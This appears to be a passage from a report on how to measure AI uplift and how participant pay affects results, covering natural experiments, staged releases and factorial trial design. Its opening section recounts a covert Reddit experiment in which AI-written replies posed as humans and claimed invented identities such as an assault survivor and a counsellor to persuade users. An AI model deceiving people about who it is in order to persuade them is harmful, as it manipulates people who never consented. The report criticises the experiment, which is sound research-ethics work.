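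They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view changes awards the successful comment a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, AI models wrote replies that the researchers posted from accounts presented as human. Each post randomly received one of three kinds of reply:

- a generic reply based only on the post
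- a personalised reply, using the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed from earlier posts
- a reply in the forum's own style, from a model trained on comments that had won deltas

The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the forum-style ones 9%. Human replies had won them about 3% of the time.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies. Each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts, while the human figure includes all direct replies, even casual ones. Compared with individual users, the personalised replies still did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters.

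The researchers also left out posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If the three groups were about the same size, these 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the AI's success rate would have been about 7%, more than twice the human rate.

A more serious problem is that the chatbots lied about who they were. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience. People may have responded to the invented experience more than to the argument. Outsiders can't separate these effects because the public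 archive does not show which model or experimental group produced each comment.

Nobody on the forum had consented. The researchers told its moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. It also issued formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

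The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The researchers decided not to publish the results, and the draft paper has been taken down.

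The experiment shows that AI replies can persuade unpaid people who don't know they are being studied. But those people had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so they are a poor guide to the average voter. Researchers can get some of the same realism with consent. Velez and colleagues did this by warning participants about possible persuasion without saying when it would happen or on what subject.

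### Staged releases

Developers often give a new product to some people before others because they can't serve everyone at once. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called these staged releases an underused source of evidence. Studying them adds little cost, because the company would release the product in stages anyway, and the people studied are actual users of the product.

The simplest design is a lottery. If 200,000 people join a waiting list, the developer can give access to a random half and compare them with those still waiting. As in a paid trial, the developer should count everyone offered access, including those who never use it.

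If access is not assigned by lottery, the order in which people get it must be unrelated to their ability or motivation. Paskov and colleagues suggest that limits on computing capacity, a region-by-region launch or user tiers could meet this condition. Tiers seem the least convincing, since people choose whether to pay for a premium subscription. A list that serves people in the order they signed up has the same weakness.

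Companies can also vary access to an AI tool among their own staff. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment at two companies in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, completed about 26% more tasks. In an earlier online experiment, developers with Copilot finished a set programming task in about 56% less time, a rate that would let them complete more than twice as many such tasks in a day. The set task probably suited Copilot better than ordinary work did, so pay is not the only possible reason for the gap.

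The comparison in a staged release ends when the people waiting get access, so it can show only short-term effects. People on the waiting list may also use a rival model or a friend's account, which dilutes the measured effect, as contamination does in a paid trial.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks, and neighbouring countries kept access. Researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in another over the same period.

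Here is an invented example, in which the numbers are units of work per week.

| Country | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| France | 110 | 112 | +2 |

The estimated effect of the ban is

(97 − 100) − (112 − 110) = −5.

Looking only at Italy would give an estimate of −3, which leaves out the effect of whatever raised output in France. Comparing the two countries only during the ban would give −15, but 10 points of that gap existed before the ban.

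The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, output in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in France. If an Italian holiday had lowered output by 4 units in those weeks, the ban's true effect would be −1. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the ban, but they can check whether output in the two countries moved together beforehand and whether the method finds an effect on a date when nothing happened.

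In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used a natural experiment, Italy's ban on ChatGPT, to study people who weren't paid to take part. They tracked more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, stopping before Good Friday. The ban had no significant effect on overall output. Italians became less likely to resolve reported problems in their code, but less experienced Italian developers became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of about 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been giving novices faulty code or distracting them.

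*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the paper, emphasised a drop in software releases during the first two working days. Its conclusions changed in a later version.

Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4% and affected novices most. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to capture a cycle of designing, writing and testing software. That is plausible, but other events are more likely to disrupt the parallel trends over a longer period. For instance, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France.

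Developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot during the ban, and searches for software that disguises a user's location jumped. Suppose 30% of developers had been using ChatGPT and a third of them got round the ban. Only 20% of developers would have lost access, so a 6.4% fall in average output would mean that their output fell by about 32%. That is possible, but such a large loss is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

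Natural experiments can disagree as much as paid trials do. Nobody paid these developers or told them they were being studied, yet two careful analyses reached different conclusions about whether ChatGPT helped novices.

### Outages and launches

An outage removes access without anyone planning it. To use one as a natural experiment, researchers have to assume that it would have happened regardless of what users were doing. An outage caused by a surge in demand breaks this assumption, and the surge may have its own effects.

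Outages can also affect more than the AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of office workers going without AI, mentions a failure at the internet company Cloudflare that took down ChatGPT and many other services in November 2025. Researchers could not use a fall in work that day to measure how much people depended on ChatGPT. A person who loses a chatbot for three hours may also just postpone a task until the evening.

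A product launch has the opposite problem, because almost everyone gains access at once. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports no detectable fall in the number of people asking Reddit for information in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but few people had adopted ChatGPT by then. Extending the study to 2024 and 2025 would capture more use, but search engines had by that time begun to answer questions on the results page and to display Reddit threads more prominently. These changes push the number of posts in opposite directions, and counting posts can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

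### What unpaid data leave out

Ordinary use contains few of the events that matter most for safety. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before an election. Only about 0.01% of them, or roughly 25, included a request for advice on how to vote, and serious misuse is probably much rarer.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 people commits a certain kind of fraud each month, and a new model raises this to 1.5 in 100,000. A developer that gives the model to a million people and withholds it from another million can expect 15 cases a month in the first group and 10 in the second. That gap could easily arise by chance. The developer would need about 8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Published misuse reports add examples but have no comparison group. For rare and dangerous tasks,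 a paid trial may be the only practical way to measure uplift.

Unpaid users aren't necessarily representative either. A survey on emotional use of ChatGPT reached only people who used the website and chose to answer, even though voice mode had at first been available only on phones. GitHub data cover developers who work in public. Even a random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users, since someone who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to appear as someone who has one. Researchers who want to describe typical users should sample people first and then their conversations.

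Developers also control most of the data. OpenAI could analyse millions of conversations because it owned the platform, whereas Velez and colleagues had to build a chatbot and recruit people to use it. Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's analysis, and a developer can decide which questions to ask and which results to publish. If developers registered their analyses publicly in advance, selective reporting would be easier to spot. If they let outside researchers run the same analyses on protected data, those researchers could check the results.

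## Measuring the effect of pay within a study

The most direct way to measure the effect of pay is to randomize both pay and AI access. In a two-by-two design, researchers randomly assign each participant to AI or no AI and, separately, to high or low pay, which creates four groups. If uplift differs between high and low pay, AI access and pay interact.

### An invented trial with 600 people

Suppose 150 people in each group attempt a laboratory task.

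| Pay | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| High | 12% | 26% | 14 points |

The interaction is 14 − 6 = 8 points. Researchers who offered only low pay would have found less than half the uplift seen at high pay.

Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, however. To calculate the uncertainty, researchers add up the variances of the four groups' success rates, using a formula in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). The standard error of the interaction is

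√[(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 150] = 0.057,

or 5.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3 to 19 points, so high pay might greatly increase uplift or slightly reduce it. If the true interaction is 8 points, a trial of this size has only about a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant one. Any significant result in the right direction would also have to be above 11 points, so it would exaggerate the truth.

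The same 600 people give a much clearer estimate of the effect of AI itself. Averaged over both pay levels, uplift is 10 points with a standard error of 2.9, and the trial has a 94% chance of detecting it. But that average describes a group split evenly between the two pay levels, which may not match any group the researchers care about. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts an old dispute about this between the statisticians Neyman and Yates. Neyman argued that varying several things in one experiment works very well if there are no interactions. Yates replied that only such experiments can reveal an interaction. Researchers can address both points by reporting the success rate in all four groups.

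### Why interactions need far larger samples

Researchers estimate the average uplift by comparing 300 people with AI to 300 without. To find the interaction, they have to estimate uplift separately at each pay level, with only 150 people in each group, and subtract one estimate from the other. The smaller groups make each estimate less certain, and the variances of the two estimates add, so the interaction has twice the standard error of the average uplift.

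Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, shows that an interaction half the size of the average effect needs 16 times as many participants for the same chance of detection. One as large as the average effect needs 4 times as many, which is the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

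In the invented trial, about 385 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the average uplift of 10 points, but the same chance of detecting the 8-point interaction would take about 2,400. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Meeting that standard for the interaction would take about 4,000 people.

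Putting fewer people in the high-pay groups saves money but makes the estimate less precise. With 50 people in each high-pay group and 250 in each low-pay group, the total is still 600, but the standard error rises from 5.7 points to 8.2 because the smallest groups contribute most of the uncertainty.

Showing that pay makes no difference also requires a large sample. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then check whether the plausible range lies within those limits. Suppose the researchers would ignore an interaction of less than 5 points in either direction. With 600 people, even an estimate of zero would have a range of about −9 to 9 on this test, so they could not rule out an important effect.

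### A bonus for checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report an experiment close to this design. They asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some worked alone, and others saw search results and quotations that an AI model had selected. In some groups, participants could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The table covers the sentences on which the AI was least confident.

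| Pay | Accuracy without AI help | Accuracy with AI help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay only | 67.3% | 73.3% | 6.0 points |
| Hourly pay and bonus | 68.9% | 72.4% | 3.5 points |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of AI help because the gain was statistically significant without the bonus but not with it. This inference is a common mistake, as the statistics blog Data Colada points out, because two effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing much. The two gains differ by only 2.5 points. Calculated from the published estimates, that difference is slightly smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The groups that had both AI help and a bonus also did the task a week later than the others, so something besides the bonus may have changed.

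The bonus may still have made people more careful. Among those working alone, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, though the increase was only just statistically significant.

A trial that finds no effect from one bonus doesn't show that pay is irrelevant, because a different bonus might have had an effect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared bonus schemes for people making decisions with AI advice. A uniform bonus could misdirect people's effort and make them less accurate, while a bonus aimed at the decisions where human judgement added most improved accuracy.

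### Separating recruitment from effort

If researchers randomly set the rate in their advertisements, higher pay can change both who joins and how hard participants work. If researchers randomly set the rate after people have joined, it can change only what participants do from then on, including whether they stay.

To separate these effects, researchers could advertise $20 an hour to some people and $40 to others, then give a random half of those who joined at $20 a surprise rise to $40. Differences between the people who got the rise and those who joined at $40 would come mainly from who accepted each offer. Differences between the people who got the rise and those who stayed on $20 would come from the money's effect on behaviour, though gratitude for the surprise might exaggerate it. Nobody would earn less than advertised. Randomising AI access within all three groups would create six,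 so the trial would need even more people.

Performance pay may increase cheating as well as effort. Suppose 10% of the high-pay control group in the invented trial secretly used AI and gained the same 14 points from it as everyone else. Measured uplift at high pay would fall from 14 points to 12.6, and the interaction would fall from 8 points to 6.6. Researchers should therefore measure AI use by controls separately at each pay level.

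### Cheaper ways to vary pay

Few laboratory trials can afford 2,400 participants, but a pilot can show whether pay changes effort. If the hours people work each week have a standard deviation of 5 and a bonus adds 4 hours, a pilot with 25 people at each pay level would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a large bonus hardly changes what people do, the researchers have less reason to worry about the pay rate in the main trial. The pilot would not show whether extra hours increase uplift.

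Researchers can also vary pay on short subtasks, such as planning one step of a procedure or finding one fault in a protocol. Each participant does some subtasks with a bonus and some without, in random order, so researchers can compare the same person's results under both conditions. If 150 people with AI and 150 without each did 20 subtasks, with a bonus on half the subtasks, the standard error of the interaction would be at most about 2.6 points, assuming the bonus affected everyone similarly. That is less than half the standard error for the 600-person trial. However, participants may save their energy for the subtasks with a bonus, which would exaggerate its effect. Researchers also can't tell from ten-minute subtasks who would persist for eight weeks.

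In a long trial, researchers could start everyone on the same pay and, halfway through, offer a random half of each group a bonus for the remaining weeks. They could then use participants' earlier scores to adjust for differences in skill. If scores from before and after the halfway point have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment removes about half of the random variation and so halves the number of people needed. The method cannot measure how pay affects early dropout, because the bonus comes after those people have left. The consent form should mention that some people may receive extra offers. Paying everyone else an equivalent sum at the end would make the trial fairer.

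### Measuring effort without varying pay

Even when everyone receives the same pay, researchers can record how hard people try. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging start and finish times, active and idle time, revisions and the number of questions participants ask the AI.

Time on task can overstate effort because it includes waiting. A participant whose AI agent works alone for twenty minutes may be doing something else. The number of attempts is more informative when participants are free to stop, since a required number measures only compliance. Only the AI group queries the model, so query counts cannot show whether the two groups tried equally hard. Early stopping is often the clearest sign of low effort. If half of the participants leave as soon as they have met the minimum for payment, the study probably measured what people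 do to qualify for payment.

If people in the AI group are still succeeding at a steady rate when most participants stop, but successes in the control group ended long before, the gap between the groups might have been wider had participants persisted longer. This is only a clue, because those who stay longest may also be the most able.

Adjusting the results to compare people who made equal effort is a mistake when AI access itself changed how hard people worked. Suppose 40 of 100 people without AI persist to the end, compared with 80 of 100 with it. In both groups, 30% of those who persist succeed, and so do 5% of those who give up. The overall success rates are 15% without AI and 25% with it, so AI raised success by 10 percentage points by keeping more people at work. A comparison of people who made the same effort would show no benefit.

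Adjusting for time also means comparing different kinds of people. Those who persist without AI may be unusually determined, while many who persist with it would otherwise have given up. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, every form of AI help made people spend longer on each sentence, as did the bonus. Adjusting for time would therefore have removed part of the effects the researchers wanted to measure.

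*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting results both with and without controls for time. The result without them should be the main one. Researchers can safely adjust for motivation measured before participants learn which group they are in, for example by recording how long each person persists with a tedious exercise. They can report effort during the trial as a separate result for each group.

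### How researchers choose and report pay

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on human-AI studies and found that only 12 discussed whether pay might have affected the results. Base pay was mentioned in 83 papers and a bonus, usually for good performance, in 52. (They also count 41 papers with base pay alone, but their other figures imply 36.) In 36 papers, researchers gave a reason for using incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. Only 5 papers discussed how researchers explained the payments to participants. In one study, researchers promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone.

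The few studies that deliberately varied pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect their trust in a model. The review covers only papers on crowdwork published up to November 2023, so laboratory uplift trials may follow different practices.

Kaur and colleagues propose a framework with five steps:

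1. Decide what the payment is for, including fair treatment of participants and the behaviour it should encourage.
2. Set the base pay, using a pilot, minimum wages, platform advice and the difficulty of the task.
3. Decide whether to offer a bonus, how large it should be, what it rewards and how it rises with performance.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the payments may have affected the results.

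They apply these steps to a published study of trip planning, which paid 20p for each correct answer. They considered a larger bonus for being right when the AI was wrong, which would discourage people from copying its advice. They rejected this because the study was meant to measure how much people relied on the AI, and the bonus would have changed how much they did. An uplift study that paid people for each question they asked a model would have the same problem.

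They suggest that published reports state the purpose of the payments, the base rate and the reason for it, the bonus rule and its maximum, and the average and median that participants earned. This would improve on most current reports. But nobody has tested whether using the framework makes results more accurate, and the fourth step relies on what people say about their own motivation. A participant who calls $20 an hour motivating may not know how much harder she would have worked for $50.

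### Reporting standards for uplift studies

Standards for uplift studies are still new. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines. None is devoted to participants' pay, but several would help a reader judge its effects. Under these, researchers should publish their plan before the trial, track AI use in both groups, and show how many people left each group and why.

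One expert told Paskov and colleagues that AI developers' published documents often leave unclear even whether participants had a day or a week. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep secure registers for trials too sensitive to describe in full, where independent reviewers could check the plan before data collection begins.

Researchers who randomise pay can also use reporting guidance from medicine. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, has a version for trials that test several treatments at once, *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* explains that the "main comparison" is the one from which researchers draw their main conclusions. In a trial of pay and AI, this could be between everyone with AI and everyone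 without it, or between only the two high-pay groups. Researchers should choose before seeing the results, because the choice can change the measured effect. In the invented trial, the first comparison gives an uplift of 10 points and the second gives 14.

### A list for judging a published study

The list is written for uplift studies, but most of it also applies to red-teaming, persuasion trials and rating studies.

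| What to look for | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment route | Did participants come from a job advertisement, a crowdwork platform, a professional network or a call for volunteers? Consider who would never have seen the offer or accepted it. |
| Rate and bonus rule | Find the hourly rate, typical total earnings and exactly what earned a bonus. Attendance bonuses keep people in the study, while success bonuses encourage both effort and cheating. |
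| Refusals | How many people did the researchers approach, how many refused and why? If people refused or withheld tasks to avoid working without AI, uplift is probably too low. |
| Dropout by group | Compare the numbers and the reasons. Equal numbers can hide different kinds of people, so look for results under several assumptions about those who left. |
| Effort | Look for hours, attempts and the share who stopped at the minimum, in each group. Distrust a main result adjusted for effort during the trial. |
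| AI use by controls | How did the researchers check, and how much would they have missed? Hidden use normally makes uplift too low. Removing only the people they caught can create a new bias. |
| Stated real-world target | Which people does the study describe, doing what and for what reasons? Without a target, nobody can say whether the result is too high or too low. |
| Likely direction of bias | Mark each problem as raising the result, lowering it or unclear, and estimate which is largest. If large problems point in opposite directions, treat the result as neither an upper nor a lower limit. |
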